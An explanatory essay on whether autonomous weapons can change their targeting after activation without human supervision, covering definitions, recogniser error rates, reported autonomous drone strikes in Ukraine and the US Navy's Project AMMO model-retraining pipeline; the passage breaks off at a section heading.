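# Can autonomous weapons adapt their targeting without human supervision?

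## What it means for a weapon to adapt its targeting

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, including landmines, shipboard guns that fire on incoming missiles by themselves, and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until their sensors find something to attack. It is a separate question whether such a weapon can also change what it attacks, or how it recognises a target, as conditions change and without human supervision.

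Some weapons can select targets without human supervision, but there is no public evidence of a fielded weapon that keeps learning after activation. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) covered 381 military systems, 175 of them weapons, for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The target-recognition software they described had "no capability to learn new target signatures once deployed", and machine learning in weapons was still experimental. Around the end of 2023, Federico Borsari, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), saw "no evidence" that anyone was using self-learning, fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Ukraine attributes three civilian deaths in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 to a Russian drone with an experimental system that selects its own targets, according to The Insider's *Ukraine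 documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

Borsari's statement is almost three years old and covered only what outsiders could see, which is often not much. A United Nations report raised the possibility that the Turkish Kargu-2, a small loitering munition, had attacked people by itself in Libya in 2020. As Borsari recounts, the UN panel had no evidence for the autonomous mode, and the manufacturer later specified that a human operator has to order the attack. It is hard to establish from outside whether a person chose the target, and harder still to establish whether the software that recognised it had changed since launch.

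### Who chooses the target, and who can stop the attack

The two definitions that dominate the debate are nearly the same. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one with autonomy in its "critical functions", meaning that it can select targets (search for, detect, identify, and track them) and attack them without human intervention. Since 2012, the US Department of Defense has defined it as a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quote the Department's 2023 wording, which explicitly counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator supervises it and can override it.

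Neither definition mentions learning. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon must be able to change its own internal states, and added that it may be able to change its own rules for doing so. Lundgren and Wood object that requiring learning lets opponents of autonomous weapons win the argument by definition, because a system that can rewrite itself in use almost certainly can't go through the testing a weapon needs before anyone may field it. The objection seems a little too strong against the wording they quote, where rule-changing is optional, but their advice to leave learning out of the definition is sound, because whether a given weapon learns then remains something to find out.

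Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, explains the American usage of "selects" in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). A person using a semi-autonomous weapon chooses the target or a specific group of targets before activating it, while an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets after a person activates it. Last-mile guidance, software that steers a weapon through the final stretch to a target a person has already chosen, is therefore semi-autonomous. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats "last mile targeting" separately from systems that are autonomous throughout an engagement. The distinction is harder to draw when a person chooses a group. The Pentagon classes the CBU-105, an American bomb that releases 40 small submunitions over a column of vehicles, as semi-autonomous because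 a person picked the column, even though each submunition finds its own vehicle. Almost any weapon would count as semi-autonomous if "group" were defined broadly enough.

The other way to sort weapons is by what a person can do once the weapon is running. With a human in the loop, the weapon may find and track an object but waits for a command before it attacks. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while someone watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. Human supervision requires a person who can follow what the system is doing and stop or correct it in time, which is difficult in many arrangements. Boulanin and Verbruggen found 49 systems that could attack without an operator's direct involvement, most of them built to protect ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles. Crews supervise these systems but switch on the autonomous mode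 for attacks that come too fast for a human to answer, so they are least able to intervene when the weapon is attacking by itself.

Work instead concludes from the same fact that human judgment belongs at the decision to launch. The submunitions of a CBU-105 attack within seconds of release, so a rule that a human must approve each attack would require 40 operators for one bomb. He argues that a blanket demand for real-time supervision might push commanders back to unguided bombs that kill more bystanders. US policy, as he reads it, requires neither a human in the loop nor one on it. His argument is reasonable for weapons whose behaviour between launch and impact is settled beforehand. It depends heavily on that condition, because a commander who takes responsibility at launch has to know what he is launching, and a weapon whose recognition software changed after launch would no longer be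 quite the weapon he approved.

The standard example of a weapon with nobody in or on the loop is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the first generation of such weapons, produced in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It attacks air-defence radars. Before launch, operators set the search area and the band of radio frequencies. The Harpy then flies to the area, switches on a seeker that detects radar emissions, and dives on a source that fits. A later model, the Harpy NG, can stay up for nine hours and follows stored priority rules, moving on to secondary targets if it doesn't find the preferred ones. Nobody approves the individual attack, but Borsari points out that the Harpy cannot learn or alter the rules of its mission, so it doesn't adapt its criteria for a target.

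### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

In machine learning, "supervision" means labelling training data, which is unrelated to a person overseeing a weapon. In supervised learning, developers train a model on examples that people have labelled with the right answer, such as whether a picture contains a truck. This labelling may happen years before anyone launches the weapon. In unsupervised learning, the model gets unlabelled data and has to find patterns in it.

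Supervised and unsupervised learning can each be used with or without human oversight. A drone may carry a model trained on pictures that people labelled and then fly with no human oversight. Software that found its patterns in unlabelled data could run in a command post and only suggest places for an analyst to look. When a manufacturer or a journalist writes that a weapon uses "unsupervised AI", the phrase could refer to how the model was trained or to the absence of human oversight, and only the second bears on whether a person can stop an attack.

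A further distinction, which gets mixed in with these, is when the learning happens. This distinction matters most for adaptive targeting. Boulanin and Verbruggen separate offline learning, which takes place in a training phase, from online learning, which takes place during use. Learning after activation is online learning. The parameters of the weapon's model (the internal numbers that determine its output) change in the field in response to what the weapon senses there. This can happen with or without labels, and with or without a person watching.

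### Four kinds of adaptation

"Adapt" covers a wide range of behaviour, so it helps to distinguish its meanings. Borsari, for instance, characterises autonomous weapons by their ability to sense and adapt to the environment, and most of what fits that description involves no learning.

1. Choosing an object within a fixed target profile. The target profile is the description, coded or learned, that a sensed object must match before the weapon attacks it. A Harpy that picks up several radars in its area and dives on one of them is choosing within a profile. The Zaporizhzhia drone probably belongs here as well. In the account given by the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, operators sent it towards a particular filling station and the software chose the object, but a Ukrainian drone expert describes a pre-programmed tool that its makers had trained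 in virtual reality.
2. Re-planning the route, the order or the priority. The Meteor, a European air-to-air missile, works out the quickest and most energy-efficient way to a target that someone else has set. The Harpy NG's switch to a secondary target is the same sort of thing.
3. Updating the recogniser, the model that scores how well a sensed object matches the target profile. Imagine a drone whose makers trained it on pictures of tanks in summer fields. Over a snowy front it adjusts its own parameters, and white-painted tanks begin to score higher. It is still looking for tanks.
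4. Changing the target profile or the goal itself. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a white paper hostile to such weapons, imagine a self-adapting system that learns to favour the enemy's logistics and ends up attacking bridges and power plants that civilians depend on. This is a scenario, and they offer no case of it.

A weapon can choose, re-plan and surprise people even when its software is entirely fixed. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe control systems that weigh the likely consequences of several actions and so cope with situations their designers never foresaw, but these systems still do only what their programming prescribes. Some programs also pick at random between options, so they can behave differently in the same situation, though engineers mostly keep this out of safety-critical equipment, including weapons. An unexpected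 flight path or an odd choice of target is therefore poor evidence that a weapon has learned anything. To show learning, one would have to show that the model itself had changed.

Updating the recogniser is harder to separate from changing the profile than the numbered list suggests. When engineers have written the profile down, for example as a band of radio frequencies, they can alter the sensor processing and leave the profile alone. In a drone with a trained model, the profile is part of the model. A "tank" is whatever the model scores highly, so every change to the parameters changes a little what counts as a tank. A recogniser that begins by accepting snow-covered tanks may later accept snow-covered tractors, though nobody decided to attack tractors and no line of code records the change. I think this is the main reason to treat even modest-sounding updates in the field as a matter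 of what the weapon attacks, rather than as maintenance.

### How a recogniser works

The older method, which dates from the 1970s, compares a sensed object with stored templates. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the software often recognises a tank by its shape and height, a missile by its speed or radio emissions, and a submarine by its sound. As a safeguard, according to Work, the weapon carries a library of approved targets and doesn't attack an object that matches none of them.

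A trained recogniser replaces the template with a model. Developers collect many images or other sensor readings, and people label them. The model scores each example, say between 0 and 1, on how much it resembles a target. A training program compares the score with the label and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to bring the two closer. After many rounds, the model gives high scores to most targets and low scores to most other examples. Developers hold back part of the data to test the model on examples it has not trained on.

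To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to set a threshold, for example 0.8, above which the weapon treats the object as a match. Wherever they set it, a real target may score below it (a missed target), and something else may score above it (a false alarm). For a given model, raising the threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed targets. A better model can reduce both, but changing the threshold alone can't. Somebody therefore has to judge before launch which mistake is worse, and that judgment strongly affects who gets hurt.

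The mistakes also differ from a tired soldier's. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite experiments in which researchers altered a picture of a lion too slightly for a person to notice, and image-recognition software relabelled it as a library. In other experiments, such software assigned over 99 per cent confidence to images in which people could recognise nothing. A high confidence score therefore doesn't guarantee that a person would agree with the label.

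A target recogniser measures how well an object fits a profile. It does not assess whether the profile describes something that may lawfully be attacked in the current circumstances, so even a correct match does not show that an attack would be lawful. The robotic sentry guns in Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey could recognise a human being but could not tell a soldier from a civilian. Systems that existed at the time also had no way to detect whether civilians were standing next to the target.

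A frozen model is a trained model whose parameters no longer change. It gives the same image the same score every time the same software is run, so its test results still apply when the weapon is used. If the model keeps learning after activation, the tests measured an earlier version of it. Boulanin and Verbruggen warn that such a model may learn something its makers never intended, and Lundgren and Wood's doubt about testing, mentioned above, comes down to the same problem. Testers can run a learning procedure through many simulated deployments, but this only shows how such models usually turn out and doesn't measure the particular model in use.

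### When the world no longer matches the training data

A frozen model cannot adapt to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions it was trained on and those in which it is used. Such shifts happen constantly in war. Colijn and Podar mention changes of uniform, but the effect of weather is better documented. According to a 2011 review cited by Boulanin and Verbruggen, template-based recognisers performed reliably in good weather against an uncluttered background, but their false detections rose significantly when either condition failed. An enemy will also cause distribution shift deliberately, with paint, netting or decoys.

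The usual test doesn't catch this. Colijn and Podar describe how developers split one dataset at random into a part for training and a part for testing. Both parts come from the same places, seasons and sensors, so the test only measures how well a model performs in conditions like those it was trained on. A model can do very well on the test data and still do badly in the next valley.

A frozen recogniser becomes more outdated as the war changes, so one that keeps learning after activation would be useful. But any mechanism that adjusts its parameters to real changes can also adjust them to misleading ones, including changes the enemy has staged.

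### Why a good recogniser can be wrong most of the time

How far one can trust a recogniser's alarm depends as much on how rare targets are among the things the sensor sees as on the detection rate, by which people tend to judge recognisers. In a hypothetical survey, a group of drones observes 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. The recogniser detects 95 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else.

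The recogniser flags 95 of the 100 targets and 2 per cent of the other 9,900 objects, which is 198. Only 95 of the 293 flagged objects, or 32 per cent, are therefore targets. If the drones attacked everything flagged, they would hit about two wrong objects for every right one, even though the recogniser classifies about 98 per cent of all objects correctly.

In general, let p be the share of real targets among all objects, d the share of targets that the recogniser detects, and f the share of non-targets that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged objects that really are targets is then

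$$\frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

With p = 0.01, d = 0.95 and f = 0.02, this gives 0.0095 / 0.0293, the same 32 per cent. The figures are hypothetical, but the formula applies to any weapon.

If a higher threshold cut false alarms to 0.5 per cent and detections to 80 per cent, 62 per cent of the flagged objects would be targets, but the drones would miss 20 targets instead of five. To reach 90 per cent while still detecting 95 targets, the recogniser would have to flag no more than about one non-target in 940. If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were targets, the original recogniser, with the same error rates, would be right in 84 per cent of its alarms, because there would be more targets to detect and fewer non-targets to mistake for them.

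I suspect this helps explain which autonomous weapons militaries have been willing to field. Work's example of a low-risk design is the CAPTOR, an American mine of 1979 that sat anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew to avoid the area, so almost everything that could trigger it was a target. The Harpy's radio band similarly limits what can trigger it, because few things on the ground emit like an air-defence radar. The LOCAAS, an American loitering weapon meant to find hidden missile launchers, could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles, or a larger area if the targets were closer. It tested successfully, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders worried about attacks on the wrong objects, especially with larger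 search areas and longer missions. They were right at least that a larger search area raises the risk, because there are only so many launchers and most of the objects a wider search adds are not launchers.

Distribution shift enters the formula mainly through f, and a small rise in f can greatly reduce the share of alarms that are right. Suppose snow, or a new pattern of camouflage netting that also hangs over farm machinery, raises the false-alarm rate from 2 to 5 per cent and nothing else changes. The recogniser still detects 95 of the 100 targets, but it now also flags 495 other objects. Only 16 per cent of its alarms are right. Its scores may look much the same as before, so someone has to check which flagged objects were real targets to notice that f has risen. A weapon that flies alone and destroys itself on impact doesn't provide that information.

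## Drones in Ukraine that chose their own targets

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded against the wall of an apartment building in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing three people. No pilot was watching through the drone's camera. Because the drone destroyed itself, outsiders have had to use wreckage and similar drones that failed to explode to work out how it chose its target. The New York Times published its investigation on 24 August, after talking to the Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage.

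### The petrol station and the propane tanks

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model that a pilot normally steers by radio. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, operators launched it with about five others towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. They had no radio link to the drones, so they could not redirect or recall them. As the drone approached, its software chose its target, most likely the station's propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise.

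The drone did not reach them because it failed to get round a building near the station, The Insider reports. It blew up beside people who were sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, died later of their injuries. Ukraine's state news agency had at first reported two dead and nine injured, according to Outlook India (2026).

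The recogniser may have worked as its developers intended. If the software did pick out a propane tank, it found the right sort of object, and three people died because the drone couldn't fly round a wall. A count of false alarms would not include these deaths. The choice of a civilian target also looks like a human decision rather than a machine's mistake, since people picked the station and trained the software on propane tanks. Local officials described attacks in the area on petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military sites, according to Rzeczpospolita.

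The evidence shows that nobody was steering the drones, but not that their software selected a target. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, the drones carried video cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, nobody detected radio signals from the group, and recovered drones contained a small commercial computer that could run recognition software. However, Rzeczpospolita points out that a drone without an antenna could be following a route that someone had programmed before launch.

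The computer's contents are better evidence. Ukrainian officials said it had no encryption, so specialists could look at the stored terrain images that helped the drone stay on course. They could also read the code that specified which categories of target to attack, which a drone that only flies to a fixed point would not need.

Ukrainian officials told the Times about the computer in the drone that carried out the deadly strike on Zaporizhzhia, but the article has no picture of that drone's remains, and the wreckage the officials showed reporters came from two other drones. The reporters photographed the computers in those two, and the manufacturer confirmed that the photographed device was its product. The interpretation of the code, however, comes from Ukrainian specialists. Russia has not publicly confirmed any of these findings.

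Ukraine's claim that Russia was using autonomous drones predates the deaths, though. Three days before the strike, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) reported a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, that Russia was using autonomous Molniya drones there in large numbers. *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reported the first confirmed shoot-down three days after the strike. According to Beskrestnov, that drone carried a mechanism meant to destroy it before anyone could examine it. Most public accounts of these drones mention him, so several articles may have only one source between them.

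Taken at face value, the stored categories confirm that the Zaporizhzhia drone was choosing targets within a fixed profile, which is the first of the four kinds of adaptation.

### Whether to call it fully autonomous

Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told the Times that these were the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting, according to Hindustan Times' paraphrase. Rzeczpospolita reports her judgment as conditional on the findings about the attack holding up. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons-technology specialist at the University of Notre Dame, writes in Salon that the strike showed "a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting" because people selected the petrol station as the target area and the software picked only the final aim point.

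Bondar and McAuliffe largely agree about what happened, but they disagree about whether the petrol station was the target or only the place to look for one. Under the American definition, the answer determines whether the weapon was semi-autonomous, meaning that a person chose its target before activating it.

If the station was the target, picking out the tanks resembles what the Lancet, a widely used Russian loitering munition, reportedly does with a vehicle. Bondar's CSIS study *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes reports that the upgraded Lancet can aim for particular weak points of its target. If an operator has already chosen the vehicle, the Lancet is only choosing where to hit it. But if the station was just a search area, the tanks were the targets, and no person chose any of them.

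Another test comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which says that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack. The operators at Zaporizhzhia did not know which object the drone would dive on, but they knew it would attack somewhere within a petrol station and could have estimated the time from the length of the flight. The user of a Harpy knows much less when sending it to search a whole area for radars.

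If the drone arrives, detects no tank and dives on the station anyway, McAuliffe's description fits better, whereas Bondar's does if it flies on and attacks a tank in the next street. The published accounts describe only one approach, which ended with the drone hitting a wall, so they don't show which it would do.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This is right about the victims, but the operators also selected the location. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, told the Times that "machines are making decisions to strike". Whether that is right depends on which decision he means, since people decided to strike the petrol station and the software then probably chose a tank.

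Bondar also means less by her label than it might suggest. In her CSIS study, she describes Russia's progress as "functional independence at the tactical edge" but says it does not amount to comprehensive autonomy. She means that developers give a drone a few narrow abilities that work without a link. A drone that can find one class of object near a place someone has chosen fits that description well. The two scholars have nothing to dispute about supervision, because nobody could monitor the drone or stop it after launch.

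### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Ukraine may have gone further in 2024. On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous drones that year. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which summarises the report, ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says they killed at least two.

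The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company. craigssmith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes him as a professional gamer and games entrepreneur. Kokhanovskyy said the drones flew towards the battlefield, then switched to a mode in which the software searched a defined area for targets and attacked them. He said they sent back no video and had no other connection to anyone. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying "Everything it sees will be killed" and reports that his company has not repeated the trial.

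Small Wars Journal writes that a manufacturer "has confirmed" the killings, but that word is too strong. Kokhanovskyy supplies the technology and has a commercial interest in the claim that his drones kill reliably by themselves. He spoke at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy hosted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. A later Small Wars Journal item, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), is more careful and adds "if confirmed". It puts the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. The two locations are close enough that they may be the same place under different names.

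The number of dead is also a problem, because it can't have come from the drones if they sent back no video or other data. Somebody must have watched from another aircraft, searched the ground afterwards, or listened to Russian radio traffic. Any of these is possible in a war that both sides film constantly, but anyone checking the number independently would have to start with that observer.

McAuliffe questions whether the drones selected their targets independently, because reports describe them as "preprogrammed". That could mean that engineers loaded a set of coordinates and the drones exploded there, without choosing targets themselves. It could also mean that engineers loaded a trained recogniser and the boundaries of an area, and the drones chose whom to kill within it. Kokhanovskyy's description of the Bakhmut test points to the second meaning, but outsiders have no other evidence.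 The claim about Bakhmut is larger than the one about Zaporizhzhia, but the evidence is weaker, because in Zaporizhzhia investigators could look in the code.

If the description is accurate, this test is also an example of the first kind of adaptation, with a target profile almost as broad as possible. The software had to detect that something was there but did not need to identify it. Only the boundary of the area separated targets from non-targets, much as the CAPTOR mine relied on deep water. This can produce few wrong targets if only enemy soldiers are inside the boundary. But a strip of front line is less dependable than deep water, because medics and wounded men are there too, and soldiers sometimes try to surrender. Without video, nobody could have called the drones off when such a person came into view.

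### What recovered V2U drones do and don't establish

The V2U is a Russian loitering munition that Ukrainians had been taking apart for more than a year before the Zaporizhzhia strike. Its first known combat use was in the Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). By mid-May, Beskrestnov estimated that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate said the drone could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence".

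The early examples didn't establish that a drone had chosen its own target in any given attack, because a person could also fly it, watching through the camera over a mobile-phone connection. The wreckage would look the same either way. But McAuliffe writes that variants recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external communications that would suggest an operator.

CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in the V2U. It bases this on the drones' lack of communications, onboard computing powerful enough for recognition software, and their behaviour in the field. Without a communications link, no one could choose or correct a target after launch, though someone may have chosen it before. The onboard computer could have run recognition software, but its power doesn't establish that it did. The main evidence that the drones selected their own targets is therefore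 their behaviour, which is open to interpretation.

The best-known incident took place in May 2025 in Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2U drones detected a cluster of vehicles near a parcel office and people at a nearby market, and selected them as targets. The drones formed a circle before diving, and he said they used colours painted on one another's wings to stay in formation.

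In the Long War Journal, John Hardie offers two explanations that would apply if the targets were civilian and the drones identified them by themselves. Either the recognition software could not reliably tell military vehicles from civilian ones, or its developers had set it to target civilian vehicles because both armies drive them. The attack came months before anyone recovered the variants without communications, so a person may instead have been watching through at least one of the cameras. That the drones "noticed" the vehicles is an inference from where they dived.

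CSIS also writes that Russia kept using and changing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". This seems to conflict with Bondar's remark that the deaths of July 2026 were the first documented ones. Both statements can be true, because "casualties" can include the wounded and the evidence about the V2U is less direct. But in that case, the July deaths were the first documented mostly because investigators could read the Molniya's computer. Autonomous drones may well have killed civilians earlier without leaving such good evidence.

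On the four-kinds scale, a V2U that picks a vehicle by itself is choosing within a profile. If the drones coordinated the circle over Velykyi Burluk themselves, that would also count as re-planning, the second kind, because they would have been adjusting their paths to one another. Neither behaviour requires the recogniser to change.

### Last-mile guidance, and what a human decides

Most of the AI that steers drones in this war provides last-mile guidance. A pilot marks a target on the video, and the software steers the drone to it for the final seconds, even if jamming has cut the radio link. Both armies use this routinely. McAuliffe describes a case from November 2025 in which a Ukrainian drone hit what was probably a Russian tank after losing contact with its pilot, who had already selected the tank. The software only corrects the drone's path to a target that a person chose, so this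 is at most the second kind of adaptation.

AI guidance apparently makes drones much more likely to hit their targets. Bondar found that drones with AI guidance often need one or two attempts per target where pilots had needed eight or nine, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells a guidance module, claims that it raises hit rates two to five times. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry said that the number of successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. That figure measures how much Ukraine uses the technology more than how well it works, since ten times as many attacks would produce ten times as many successes at the same hit rate.

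The ministry also ran tests that month in which each drone had to detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, lock on to it and hit it while the pilot kept his hands off the controls. The ministry said that a human makes the decision to use the technology, but that doesn't necessarily mean a human chooses the target. The pilot may have picked out a particular vehicle before switching on the guidance, or he may have pointed the drone at a road and let the software find whatever was driving along it.

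McAuliffe reports that the ministry's rules require a human in the loop for "combat" decisions, with people verifying targets in the final stages. NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) reports how Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, described the interceptors that hunt Russia's Shahed attack drones. He said in June that the operator sees the moving targets, selects one and gives the command, and that the interceptor homes in by itself only after that.

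But in July Fedorov also said that Ukraine had carried out strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. He said Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone, and Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from these attacks. A person who can't see the flight probably can't verify the target in its final stages, so the rule either has an exception for tests or covers less than its wording suggests.

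Last-mile guidance and independent target selection can look identical from outside. Hindustan Times notes that the two kinds of drone may share an airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in their software and in whether a person made the final choice. Video doesn't reliably distinguish them either. The maker of the Lancet claimed hits on fast Ukrainian sea drones, which seemed to be evidence of autonomous guidance in the last phase, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked more like a pilot's. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's long-range weapons, treats guidance that continues after the link fails as something Russia already uses, but attributes independent target selection to reports from Ukrainian intelligence.

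### Why jamming pushes both sides to remove the link

Both armies rely on jamming, which stops many radio-controlled drones well short of their targets, Hindustan Times reports. The first remedy was last-mile guidance, which steers the drone for only the final seconds of flight. Longer-range jammers cut the link earlier, so the drone must also navigate without a pilot or satellite signals, for instance by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground.

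Once a drone can do that, the radio becomes a liability, because enemy detectors can pick up its signal, which can also reveal where the operator is. "A UAV detector no longer saves you," Beskrestnov warned in the post that Levytska reported. Without a radio there is no link to jam, and Ukraine has responded to the autonomous Molniya by shooting it down with interceptor drones.

None of this requires the software to choose a target. Outlook India points out that resistance to jamming doesn't by itself make a drone an autonomous weapon. If the target is stationary, a person can mark it on a picture before launch and the drone can fly to it, ignoring everything else. In principle, somebody could have marked the tanks at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station this way. If nobody did, perhaps the operators lacked a good enough picture, the drone could navigate only roughly to the right place, or the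 operators wanted to test the software. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing such drones over the city since May.

Software that can choose a target is more necessary when the target moves or its position is unknown at launch. A vehicle may be anywhere along a road by the time the drone arrives. If jamming has cut the link by then, the software has to make the choice, or the one-way drone will be lost without hitting anything. McAuliffe adds that armies have an incentive even without jamming, because drones that need no pilot would let them fly far more drones with the same number of people.

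A drone can also avoid jamming and keep its human pilot by trailing a glass fibre, which carries the video and commands without emitting a radio signal. Russia adopted such drones on a large scale before Ukraine did, and Euromaidan Press, again citing Beskrestnov, reports that Russia is testing a fibre-optic Molniya. Russia has also used networks in which drones relay one another's signals, and relied on them more after SpaceX cut off its troops' unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026. Jamming is therefore a strong reason to give up an ordinary radio link, but a weaker reason to give up the human choice of target. This matters for supervision because a person can't stop an attack in time over a link that the enemy has jammed or the designers have left out.

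### Whether any of these drones changed after launch

There is no public evidence that the model's parameters changed during flight in any of these cases. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that weapons with machine learning "adapt in real time" and respond to countless stimuli, so nobody can fully predict their choices, but a model with fixed parameters can be unpredictable too.

The evidence from Zaporizhzhia suggests that the drones were trained before use and did not learn during it. Specialists found stored target categories, and Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, a drone expert quoted by Rzeczpospolita, thought the makers had done the training beforehand. Beskrestnov told NV much the same about the neural network in these drones generally. Kokhanovskyy claimed that his drones attacked everything they found, but he did not mention learning. The V2U's lack of communications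 does not show whether its model could learn during use.

Investigators could test whether the drones' models learn in flight by recovering several drones with readable computers and comparing their parameters. Drones from one batch should leave the workshop with identical models. If two that flew different routes still had the same parameters, their models had not learned before the drones stopped working. If the parameters differed, investigators would have to rule out a software update between the two launches. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

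A one-way drone would also gain little by learning. The Ukrainian unit that shot down a V2U near Pokrovsk said the drone can fly for up to an hour, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s forces shoot down Russia’s new AI-powered drone in Donetsk region*. Anything it learned in that time would be lost in the explosion unless it could transmit it first, and the later V2Us have no link for doing so.

The recognisers seem to change between flights. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that Beskrestnov has repeatedly said Russia uses the V2U to train its neural network. He believes the autonomous Molniya benefits from that experience. If he is right, developers collect material from earlier attacks, train a new version of the model on the ground and load it into later drones. This is the third kind of adaptation, updating the recogniser, but each drone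 still flies with a frozen model. An early V2U could send video over the mobile network, but later drones may supply less material, because a drone with no link sends nothing back. Developers would then have to rely on other drones that watch from a distance, or on footage that Ukrainians post online.

Russia also has a system meant to shorten this cycle. Mushtra-E, which the drone maker Kronshtadt developed with a state research institute, automates the retraining of recognisers for military drones. CSIS says it takes in new images, validates them, retrains the model and sends the result back to the aircraft. It accepts only data from the user's own drones, and there are versions for permanent airbases, units in the field and air force headquarters. It is meant to deal with distribution shift by keeping recognition reliable as conditions at the front change.

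Kronshtadt's own claims are weak evidence, because CSIS found that the company had promised much more autonomy than its drones showed in combat. By August 2025, industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy. CSIS doesn't connect Mushtra-E with the V2U or the Molniya. But if the system works as described, a unit near the front could fly drones with a different recogniser from the one testers had approved, even though no drone had learned anything in the air. Human supervision of the weapon's targeting would then depend on who checks the new model before the next launch and how much time they have.

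## The US Navy's retrained mine detector, and what learning without people would need

The US Navy has a system that does much the same job as Mushtra-E, and far more is public about it. Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) retrains the recognisers that underwater drones use to find mines. The Navy began it in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. Retraining a recogniser is the third kind of adaptation, but in AMMO people take part in nearly every step, and the drones only search. The work those people do shows what a weapon would need in order to learn without them.

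### How Project AMMO updates a recogniser

A drone surveys the seabed, and a frozen model picks out shapes that might be mines. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that this had mostly replaced the tedious work of sailors going through the footage to tell fish traps from explosives. Sailors still review the images when they clear a shipping lane.

A recognition model that works on one seabed may fail on another. Nick Ksiazek, the Marine Corps major who led the project at DIU, told Bloomberg that finding an object on sand is different from finding it on rock or among debris. When the model performs poorly, the drones' sensor data go to developers, among them Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, according to ExecutiveBiz. Five software companies supply the developers' tools. DIU's *Arize Ai* describes one that groups similar images so that developers can spot a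 new type of target sooner. The developers retrain the model, convert it for the drone's computer and send it back. The Navy can now send the updated model to a drone by radio while the drone is at the surface, without lifting it out of the water.

The public accounts are vaguer about who labels the new images and who approves the new model. DIU wants a pipeline in which the armed forces can validate a model before they redeploy it, but its description doesn't specify who sets the pass mark or who signs off. Domino Data Lab, one of the suppliers, published a case study called *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*. It quotes Commodore Shaun Lieb, whose task force used the system, as saying his people could update the models while "remaining confident in their performance", but it doesn't describe the test that gave them this confidence.

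### From six months to six days

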